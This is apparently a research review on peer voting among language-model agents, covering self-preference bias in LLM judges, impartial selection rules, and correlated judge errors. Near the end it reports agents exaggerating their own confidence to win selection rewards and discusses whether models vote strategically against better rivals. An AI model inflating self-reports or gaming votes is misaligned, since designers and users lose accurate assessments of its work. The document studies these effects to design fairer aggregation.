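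| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer is right | 85 questions | 30 questions |
| Self-votes when right | 83 of 85 | 24 of 30 |
| Self-votes when wrong | 9 of 15 (60%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Overall self-vote rate | 92% | 52% |
| Votes for another agent's text with the same mistake | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Favouritism | 0 points | 20 points |

The strong agent votes for its own answer 92% of the time without favouring its own work. The weak agent does favour its own work, although it votes for itself only 52% of the time. The strong agent casts nine votes for its own wrong answers. Hiding authorship would not prevent those votes, because the strong agent makes the same mistake whoever wrote the text.

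### Self-recognition and questions with known answers

Early research focused on favouritism. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models could recognise their own news summaries, and that the models that were better at this preferred their own summaries more strongly. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning strengthened both effects. But news summaries have no answer key, so a strong model that preferred its own may have been right.

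*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which only one answer was right.

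Most self-preference among strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics solution in such a pair, the solution was correct 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems also tended to be better judges.

A self-vote counts as harmful only when the model's own answer is wrong and the other is right. Strong models face this choice less often, but when they faced it on mathematics and factual questions, they were more likely than weaker models to choose their own wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of these comparisons on mathematics and 73% on factual questions, compared with 33% and 30% for Llama-3.2-3B.

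The 86% figure probably exaggerates the problem. It is an average over seven opponents, and Qwen chose itself every time against five of them. Those five were weaker models that had probably solved very few of the problems Qwen got wrong, yet each counts as much in the average as GPT-4o, against which Qwen chose itself 53% of the time.

These results also don't show why models choose their own wrong answers. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may lack the knowledge to judge other answers to it.

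### Comparing a model's own mistakes with another model's

To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies with a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which a judge had preferred, or might have preferred, its own inferior answer to a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also inferior, and measured how the probability of a vote for the inferior answer changed. The table shows some of the results in percent. MMLU is the general knowledge test, and XSUM is a set of news articles to summarise.

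| Judge | Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 52.8 | 42.5 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |

The control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. In the rerun of the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for another model's.

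The average percentage reduction across the 50 experiments slightly understates the remaining bias. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured the other model's mistakes. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

The models differed from the average. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B kept about a third of their measured preference. This matters more for peer votes than the average does, because groups that vote on answers usually consist of strong models. However, the two results come from only 50 and 58 questions, and the models date from 2024.

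A strong model's mistakes may be more convincing than those of the models in the control, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake, and then using only models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Most harmful self-votes in these experiments were therefore errors of judgment, but some large models favoured their own work.

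### Style, familiarity and shared beliefs

A model that favours its own text must be responding to something in it, and Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to identify what in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices, then judge pairs of these answers. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons, although it deserved to win only 66%. The weaker models chose their own answers less often than they deserved to win.

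When a judge's own answer was the wrong one in a pair, the judge was much more likely to prefer an answer it identified as its own (a correlation of 0.63). This fits the theory that recognition causes preference. Having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, was meant to weaken recognition, but it increased both recognition and harmful self-preference.

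According to the researchers, once the styles matched, judges could still tell the answers apart by the opinions expressed in them, and picked the one they agreed with. This weakens the case that judges prefer their own answers because they recognise them. A judge that can't tell which answer it wrote may label the one it agrees with as its own. It would then appear to recognise and prefer its own answers even if authorship made no difference to its choice.

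Style had some influence. In another test, the researchers swapped the explanations attached to the judge's option and the rival's. The three stronger models then chose the rival's correct option more often, while the weaker ones chose it less often. Strong models thus favored their own way of explaining things even when it supported an option they had rejected.

Another theory is that models prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of perplexity. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, judges scored 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health among the outputs with the lowest perplexity. Low perplexity therefore doesn't explain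 all of the self-preference on programming tasks, while on health questions almost no self-preference remained once perplexity was similar.

### Self-preference when models rank every answer

Most of these experiments compared two answers at a time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a peer vote. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers, including its own, with the names hidden and the order randomized.

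The researchers' main measure compares the place a model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven models gave it. Models put their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the others did. The table shows six of the eight models. The average places are derived from the paper's figures for mean rank and win rate, and the final column compares scores on a scale from 0 to 5.

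| Model | Own answer's place, by itself | By the other seven | Rank difference | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but this mostly reflects the quality of its answers, since the other models also ranked it first overall. The other models placed its answers second on average, so its rank difference could be at most about 1, and it was 0.97. The measure therefore can't show whether Opus would have favoured itself more if its answers had been worse.

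GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case of self-preference. It ranked its own answers near the top, while the other models ranked them in the middle. GPT-5.6 Terra's rankings showed much the same pattern, although it scored its own answers lower than the other models did. Terra may give every model low scores, which would hide self-preference in its scores but not in its rankings.

Agents with these preferences would often vote for their own answers in a single-choice vote. Opus ranked its own answer first on at least 95% of questions, while the other models ranked Opus's answer first on about 65% of questions on average. Sol would probably also vote for itself on most questions, even though the other models rarely ranked its answer first.

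The rank difference could come from favouritism or from a model applying the same standards when it writes and when it ranks. A model that values thoroughness will tend to write thorough answers and rank them highly, but it might rank another model's thorough answer just as highly. Ansari and colleagues therefore call the effect an affinity for a model's own output. They had not finished collecting doctors' ratings, so it is also unclear whether Sol or the other seven judged Sol's answers more accurately.

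The size of the effect depends on the task. When the same models ranked simulated conversations with patients, they ranked their own conversations only 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other models ranked them.

### Self-scores and peer scores

*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a wider range of subjects. In it, 12 models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored every answer, including their own, from 1 to 10. Most scored their own answers higher than their peers did, but several scored them about the same or lower. The paper's rankings leave out self-scores.

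Across the 12 models, accuracy on 264 TruthfulQA questions had a correlation of 0.904 with the average score from peers but only 0.538 with models' scores of themselves. This difference is a good reason to use peer scores for a leaderboard, but weaker evidence of self-preference than it appears.

Each peer score averages scores from 11 judges, so differences in strictness largely cancel out, but a self-score depends on the strictness of one judge, and strictness varied widely. In the main experiment, the models with the highest peer scores also tended to be the strictest judges. If a strong, strict model gives itself 7 and a weak, generous one gives itself 8, self-scores will be a poor measure of accuracy even if neither model favours its own work. A fairer test would first subtract each judge's average score for all answers from the scores it gives.

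Margalit and colleagues also checked whether models did better on questions they had written themselves. Peer models rated their answers to these questions only 0.04 points higher on average. Members of a group could therefore write the test questions without gaining much of an advantage, although the effect was about 0.4 points for some models.

### Labels that tell a judge which answer is its own

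A judge that can't identify its own answer may still favour one labelled as its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of labels from that of authorship with a task that involved no writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored the resulting sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

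The models' tastes were distinct enough for a simple program to identify which model had chosen a set in 51% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. When the sets were unlabelled, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores, but other judges often favoured those sets too. Adjusting for this and for differences in strictness left an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to almost zero without two judges that hardly distinguished between sets, giving one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time.

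The average was near zero, but the researchers also found large differences between judges, so some may have favoured their own sets while others marked them down. Still, the result suggests that shared taste alone produces little self-preference when no text is involved. The passage questions in Mahbub and Feng's study were different because judges were defending a belief about a fact.

The researchers then told judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and the real author made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's.

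The effect was weaker for written research proposals, which scored 0.20 points higher out of 10 when labelled as the judge's own. Judges rated proposals with this label as more novel and exciting but slightly less feasible.

By contrast, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when Ansari's group showed the model names. The label may explain the difference, because "your own" clearly identifies a model's answer, while a model given a list of names may not know which one is its own. Seeing the names could also lead a judge to defer to another model because of its reputation.

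### NomicLaw: self-votes in a game with points

Agents may also vote for themselves because the rules reward it. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed laws to deal with dilemmas about AI, argued for them, and voted over five rounds. An agent could vote for its own proposal, and it earned 10 points if that proposal won and 5 if the vote was tied.

In groups of ten different models, self-vote rates ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 to 44% for Llama 3. In groups of five copies of one model, the rates reached 74% for Qwen 3 and 87% for Llama 2. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity reduces self-voting.

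The comparison doesn't establish that, because the groups also differed in size. An agent voting at random would choose itself 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% of the time in a group of five. Chance doesn't account for a rate of 87%, but a fair test would use groups of the same size.

The scoring also encouraged self-votes. If five agents won equally often, each would average 2 points per round. If all five always voted for themselves, they would tie every round and earn 5 points each. This incentive was even stronger in groups of ten, where agents that won equally often would average only 1 point. The scoring therefore can't explain why agents in mixed groups voted for themselves less, but it makes all the self-voting rates a poor guide to what agents would do without such rewards.

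Style can't explain the high self-voting rates among copies either, since all five copies wrote in much the same way. The agents could see the full record of proposals and votes, so they probably knew which proposals were theirs. There was no right answer, so it is impossible to tell which self-votes were justified. Llama 3 had the highest self-voting rate in the mixed groups but won only one of 120 rounds.

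### Hiding names and rewording answers

Hiding names is easy, but its measured effects are small and inconsistent. When names were hidden, GPT-5 voted for itself less often in Tian's experiment, while the models in Ansari's favoured themselves slightly more. Chae's experiment gives a stronger reason to hide authorship, because the words "your own" changed scores regardless of the real author. A designer should also remove an agent's earlier messages before it votes, because otherwise the agent can find its own answer in the conversation despite neutral labels.

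Even when names are hidden, the text of an answer contains clues about which agent wrote it. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judge then recognized its own answer less often and voted less often for its own wrong answers. Human raters found the edited and original answers equally good, and the edits affected judges less when neither answer was their own. Rewriting programs in a different style without changing what they did had a similar effect.

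Paraphrasing the rival's answer in the judge's style increased the bias, so more rewriting is not necessarily better. Rewording also cannot hide an answer's conclusion without making the answer useless to voters. It can therefore reduce favouritism based on style, but does little about a mistake that the voter still believes.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before deciding could help with mistaken beliefs. Chen and colleagues compared judges that gave only a verdict with judges that first reasoned step by step, and with models trained to reason at length. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one.

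| Judge and task | Verdict only | Step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, factual questions | 63.6 | 40.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 73.4 | 68.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, programming | 50.2 | 30.1 | 5.4 |

Reasoning helped most when the judge could check the work, and least on factual questions, because reasoning can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know. The reasoning models judged their own answers, not those of the models in the other columns, so the last column covers different mistakes.

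Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control and found no consistent reduction in favouritism, which seemed to increase in the Qwen models. The two findings are compatible because reasoning can make a judge less likely to accept any wrong answer without reducing the extra credit it gives to its own. A group that wants right answers still benefits from fewer votes for wrong ones, even if some favouritism remains.

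### Changing the model

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to correct the bias inside the model by steering its activations, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. They calculated the direction in which activations differed between biased and unbiased verdicts, then shifted the activations slightly in that direction whenever the model judged a new pair. They also tested a method that found the direction by optimisation.

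Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summary was better. The table shows the percentage of votes that each method reversed. A good method would reverse only the votes in the first column. The steering results are from tests that hid authorship.

| Method | Unjustified self-votes | Justified self-votes | Justified votes for the rival |
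|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about the bias in the prompt | 0 | 100 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Steering by comparison | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Steering by optimisation | 97 | 47 | 50 |

Steering corrected almost every unjustified self-vote, but mostly by making the model vote against its own summaries regardless of their quality. Suppose an agent casts 100 self-votes, of which 60 are justified. Steering by optimisation would correct about 39 of the 40 unjustified votes but wrongly reverse 28 of the justified ones. Fine-tuning would correct about 20 and wrongly reverse seven, which is a slightly better result overall. It would also preserve far more of the agent's justified votes for its rival.

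The reminder reportedly reversed every justified self-vote and no unjustified ones, which is hard to believe because the model had no answer key to distinguish them. The labels or the calculation may contain an error, so the result is weak evidence that reminders fail. The steering results come from one small model and one kind of task, and the method requires access to a model's activations, which designers who use commercial models usually don't have.

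## Rules that stop an agent from influencing its own selection

A designer who can't correct an agent's bias can limit its effect by ignoring every vote the agent casts for its own answer. This works against an agent that simply overrates its own work, but an agent can still help itself through its votes on the other answers.

### What discarding self-votes leaves open

Suppose C votes for A, D votes for B, and B votes for C. A rates B's answer the best of the other three. If A votes for B, B wins 2-1-1. If A votes for D instead, every answer has one vote, and a fixed tie-breaking order with A at the top elects A, even though A didn't vote for itself. A random draw would also reward the switch by raising A's chance of winning from zero to 25%.

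Scores have the same weakness. Margalit and colleagues point out that an agent's scores for its competitors still affect its own rank, even when the ranking leaves out self-scores.

Discarding self-votes also discards information. In the earlier example, it would remove all 92 of the strong agent's self-votes, 83 of which were for correct answers.

Banning agents from voting for their own answers can reverse the result if the designer has merged matching answers into one candidate. If three agents answer 8 and one answers 9, the first three have to vote for 9 and the fourth for 8, so 9 wins 3-1. The ban should therefore cover only an agent's own text, so that the agent can still vote for another agent's text with the same answer. The rules below treat each text as a separate candidate.

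### Impartial rules

A selection rule is impartial if no agent's ballot can change that agent's own chance of winning. An agent's ballot may still affect which of the others wins.

Impartiality therefore doesn't make every ballot honest. An agent that wants a model from its own family to win can still misreport its opinion of the others. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that under any deterministic rule that lets any of three or more candidates win, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, unless one voter decides every outcome. Impartiality is a weaker requirement than removing every incentive to vote dishonestly, but it is enough for agents that care only about their own selection.

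Choosing the winner at random is impartial but ignores the votes. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) measures how closely a rule follows the votes by dividing the winner's average number of votes by the highest vote count. A rule's guarantee is the lowest value this ratio can take. Plurality voting has a guarantee of 1, but it isn't impartial.

### Why an impartial rule sometimes elects the wrong agent

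*Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) shows that the conflict appears with only two agents. Suppose A and B vote for each other and a fixed order breaks the tie in A's favor. If B then withdraws its vote, A must still win, because B's ballot can't change B's chance of winning, which was zero. A therefore wins with no votes while B has one, so a deterministic impartial rule for choosing one winner has a guarantee of zero.

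Choosing the winner partly by chance helps, but if agents may abstain, no impartial rule can guarantee a winner with more than half the top vote count on average. Suppose two agents, A and B, vote for each other and a coin flip decides the winner. If B withdraws its vote, B's chance of winning must stay at one half, because an impartial rule doesn't let an agent's vote affect its own chance. B now has the only vote, so the winner has half a vote on average, compared with a top count of one. Favouring one agent in the original tie would make the result worse when the other had the only vote.

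Requiring every agent to vote doesn't remove the conflict. Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin studied groups in which each agent names exactly one other. They proved that no deterministic impartial rule can meet two modest requirements at once: always selecting an agent that all the others name, and never selecting one that nobody names.

With three agents, no rule can both keep each agent's ballot from affecting its own chance of winning and always select an agent who has the votes of both others. Suppose A votes for B, B for C, and C for A, and that A wins. If A votes for C instead, C has the votes of both other agents and should win. But A's ballot can't affect A's chance of winning, so A must still win. The same argument works if B or C wins the original vote.

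A lottery also weakens this result. If each of the three agents has a one-third chance of winning in the original vote, A keeps that chance after switching its vote to C, so C can win at most two thirds of the time. The winner then has at most 5/3 votes on average, or 5/6 of C's two votes.

### Separating voters from candidates

Noga Alon and colleagues proposed the simplest useful lottery in 2011. A coin toss makes each agent either a voter or a candidate. Only votes from voters for candidates count, and the candidate who receives the most wins. A random draw breaks ties and, if there are no candidates, chooses among all the agents. The rule is impartial because an agent whose ballot counts can't win.

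The rule guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least 1/4 as many votes as the agent with the most votes. That agent is a candidate half the time. When it is, an average of half its supporters are voters, so half of its votes count, and the winner has at least that many. If only one agent votes, its vote counts only when it is placed among the voters and the recipient among the candidates, which happens a quarter of the time. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, prove that the same guarantee holds when agents give numerical scores.

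In the four-agent example, the coin tosses can divide the agents in 16 ways. If A and C are the voters, only A's vote for B counts, so B beats D. If C and D are the voters, A and B tie with one vote each. If B and C are the voters, A beats D with C's vote, although B has the most votes overall. Over all 16 divisions, B wins 37.5% of the time, C 28.1%, A 25% and D 9.4%.

If A votes for D instead of B, the four votes form a ring and each agent wins 25% of the time. The change lowers B's chance of winning without raising A's.

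### The permutation rule

Fischer and Klimm's permutation rule discards fewer votes, because agents become voters one at a time:

1. Put the agents in random order. The first becomes the provisional leader, with a count of zero.
2. For each later agent, count the votes it has from agents earlier in the order, leaving out the leader's vote.
3. If this number is at least equal to the leader's count, the later agent becomes the leader. Its count now includes the old leader's vote.
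4. The leader at the end of the list wins.

Suppose the order is C, A, D, B. C leads first with a count of zero. A's only vote is from C, which the rule ignores while C leads, but A still matches C's count and takes the lead. C's vote then counts, which gives A a count of one. D has no votes, so A stays in the lead. B has votes from A and D, and D's alone matches A's count, so B wins. Voting for D instead would not have kept A in the lead, because the rule ignores the leader's vote when it compares the leader with a challenger and counts a ballot only once its author can no longer win.

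Fischer and Klimm prove that this rule guarantees 1/2, the most any impartial rule can achieve when abstentions are possible. Across the 24 orders in the example, B wins 12 times, and A and C win six times each.

| Rule | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins | Winner's average share of the top vote count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality without self-votes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random partition | 25% | 37.5% | 28.1% | 9.4% | 64% |
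| Permutation | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Both lotteries give A a 25% chance of winning because any impartial rule that treats agents alike must do so. When the votes form a ring, such a rule gives each agent 25%. A can create the ring by changing its own ballot, but under an impartial rule that can't affect A's own chance, so A must have 25% before the change as well. B can therefore win at most 75% of the time, even though it leads the honest count.

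Guarantees improve when every agent names exactly one other agent. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) reports that the permutation rule then guarantees exactly 2/3 and the best known rule about 0.669. No rule can guarantee more than 3/4 for groups of every size.

They contribute a rule that uses a prediction of the winner, for example from a language model that isn't voting. The rule puts the predicted agent last in the order, so that nearly all of its votes count. With one vote per agent, this guarantees a winner with as many votes as the top agent if the prediction is right, and at least half as many if it is wrong. In the four-agent example, placing B last makes B win in all six possible orders. Placing A last makes A win in four orders and C in two, so the winner always has one vote, half of B's total. The vote limits the damage from a wrong prediction,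 so it is useful even when a designer has an outside model good enough to choose the winner directly.

### The cost in accuracy

These guarantees concern votes, which may be wrong. To separate errors caused by the rule from the voters' mistakes, suppose only B's answer is right and the other three agents all recognise this. B can't vote for itself, so it votes for A. Plurality always elects B, 3-1. The permutation rule elects B in 75% of cases and fails whenever B comes first in the order. The partition rule elects B in only 47%, mostly because it makes B a voter half the time.

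An even simpler impartial rule is to draw one ballot at random and elect the agent it names. An agent's own ballot can only elect someone else, so changing it doesn't affect that agent's chance of winning. In the example above, the rule also elects B 75% of the time. Its guarantee for four agents is 3/4, and the worst case is a 2-1-1 split. According to Fischer and Klimm, no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4 for four agents with one vote each.

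By this measure, a four-agent group can't do better than using a single ballot. That is a large loss, since combining ballots added 6.9 percentage points of accuracy in the earlier test with ten GPT-4 voters.

These rules lose less in large groups, where an agent can receive more votes. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* cites a rule by Bousquet, Norin and Vetta under which the selected agent's average share of the top vote count approaches 1 as that count grows. In a group of four, however, no agent can receive more than three votes from the others.

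### What practical methods give up

Researchers have designed other impartial methods for grants and conference papers, where dozens of applicants review one another and several can win. These methods avoid some of the drawbacks above by relaxing other requirements.

*PEERNOMINATION* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) introduced a method of the same name in which the number of winners can vary. If a quarter of the applicants should win, an applicant wins when at least half of its reviewers rank it in the top quarter of the applications they read. The method decides each case separately and never uses the applicant's own ballot. When a quarter of a reviewer's list isn't a whole number, a lottery decides whether to round it up or down.

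The paper's smallest example has one prize and three agents whose first choices form a ring. Each agent wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others. There is exactly one winner only 22% of the time, no winner 4% of the time, and two or three winners the remaining 74% of the time.

In the four-agent example, each agent ranks three others, so a first place counts as a nomination with probability 0.75. B needs two nominations, so it wins 56% of the time, and otherwise nobody wins. This could be acceptable in a system that can decline to answer, but using a fixed order to pick a winner in those cases would again let an agent influence its own selection. If A were first in the order, it could vote for D, leave B one nomination short, and win every time. Mattei and colleagues warn that adjusting the threshold after reading the ballots, to get the right number of winners, has a similar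 flaw.

PeerNomination loses little accuracy in larger groups. In simulations with 120 agents that each reviewed nine others, it was nearly as accurate as a Borda count with honest voters.

*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) describes ExactDollarPartition, which selects a fixed number of winners. It divides the agents into clusters, and each agent distributes one point among agents outside its own cluster. A cluster's share of all the points determines how many winners it gets, and its highest-scoring members take those places. An agent can't raise its cluster's share or its own score, because it always gives its whole point to other clusters.

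Shares are rarely whole numbers. In the paper's example, four clusters earn 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 of five places, and a lottery decides which one gets the extra place. The researchers prove that no fixed way of rounding such shares can always fill the right number of places and remain impartial. The method also discards all comparisons within a cluster. This can be useful, because agents that might collude can't help one another if the designer puts them in the same cluster. For language models, a cluster could hold all the models from one company.

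The method is poorly suited to choosing one winner from four agents. With two clusters of two, each cluster receives half the points however the agents vote, so the method picks between them by coin toss. If each agent is its own cluster and gives its whole point to its favourite, the method amounts to drawing one ballot at random.

### Do language models vote strategically?

All of this theory assumes that agents vote strategically to get their own answers selected. An agent may instead vote sincerely but overrate its own answer. If it can't vote for itself, it will vote for the answer it rates second best, which may well be its strongest rival and which a strategic agent would avoid. Impartial rules address strategic voting, but they don't correct an agent's tendency to overrate its own answer.

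There is little evidence on whether models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* describes a test with 600 small elections, in half of which the model can gain by voting dishonestly. The model sees the other four ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could have cast. The paper reports no results for language models, only baselines such as random voting, which succeeds in 22% of the elections where dishonesty can help. It also reports finding no peer-reviewed study that had measured this behaviour. The test gives models preferences over options that aren't their own answers, so it wouldn't show how they vote on answers that compete with their own.

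*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied groups of six agents, built from two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which the two most confident agents advanced to the next stage. The researchers fixed each agent's work and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported confidence was 0.218 higher when the prompt offered a reward for selection than when the prompt was neutral. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection.

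Penalising inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The penalty grew with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration was barely penalised and could still win the whole reward. A second rule, added to the penalty, deducted the value of being selected from the agents' payoffs, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. In tests where agents could look up their expected payoffs, the deduction cut the share crossing the cutoff from 75.3% to 2.1%. It works only if the designer knows what selection is worth to the agent.

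These agents exaggerated the value of their own work, but they didn't vote against better rivals, which would require identifying the strongest competitor and deliberately passing it over. NomicLaw rewarded agents for winning votes, but its agents could vote for themselves. A direct test would be to show an agent the same rival answers twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a reward for winning, and check whether it stops voting for the best one.

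An ordinary peer vote offers no such reward, so it is hard to justify losing accuracy to an impartial rule. Hiding the votes until everyone has finished also makes manipulation harder, since switching to D helps A only if A can guess the other three ballots. An impartial rule is easier to justify if developers train models on how often they win. Margalit and colleagues describe their agents as evaluators that were not trying to win, but suggest partition rules for models that learn to improve their rank on a peer-scored leaderboard.

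A designer who rewards agents for winning can avoid the lotteries by using a panel of judges. Every vote can then count, because no judge is a candidate. This requires extra models, and a judge may still favour an answer from its own model family.

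## When voters make the same mistakes

Agents in a peer vote can be wrong on the same questions. Even honest judges who have no answers of their own can make the same mistakes as each other. Simply counting votes can't correct a mistake that most voters share.

### From correlation to an effective number of votes

Voters have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same questions more often than independent voters would be. Suppose two voters are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are expected to be wrong on 9% of questions (0.3 × 0.3). If both are wrong on 17.2% instead, the correlation between their errors is 0.39, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means they are always wrong together.

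The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a number of independent voters. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples:

1. Give each voter a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every other question. Call the variance of these numbers v, and assume it is the same for all voters.
2. The average of the numbers for one question is the share of voters who are wrong on it. With k independent voters, this share has variance v/k.
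3. If the average correlation between two voters' errors is r, the variance rises to v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.
4. A group of n independent voters has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The variance matters because a majority vote fails when more than half of the voters are wrong. If independent voters are usually right, the share who are wrong stays near its average and seldom passes one half. Correlated errors make that share vary more, so it can pass one half more often.

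| Voters | Effective votes, r = 0.1 | Effective votes, r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.18 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.56 |

For nine voters and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As the group grows, the result approaches 1/r, so adding voters with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

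### Nine judges and the simulation of independence

The 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In the main task, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. SNLI is the same task with other sentences, and AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of these three datasets, split equally among low, medium and high human disagreement. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the correct answer doesn't depend on which label most people chose.

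Kohli then simulated judges who were just as accurate but independent. For the three tasks with human labels, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label at each of the three levels of human disagreement. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random from those rates, regardless of how the other judges voted, and took the majority. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
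|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the panel scored 22 points below the simulation and got only two more items right than its best judge. On the other three sets, the best judge beat the panel. As in Tian's experiment, using a panel still protected against choosing a poor model. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, 4.5 points below the panel.

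A unanimous verdict was also weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 290 of those verdicts (90.9%) were right. If the judges had made their errors independently, more than 99.9% would have been right. Unanimity was still informative, since accuracy was only 63.1% when at least one judge dissented.

Changing how the votes were combined recovered little of the loss. The two standard methods, Dawid and Skene's procedure and weighting by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't help either, and on MNLI it reduced accuracy to 69.2% and the effective number of votes to 1.94.

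### Ambiguous items and human voters

On three of these four sets, an answer counts as an error if it differs from the most common human label, and annotators often disagreed about the label. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. On 22 of these, fewer than half of the annotators chose the "correct" label, and on average 35% chose the panel's answer. Some of the shared errors are therefore defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

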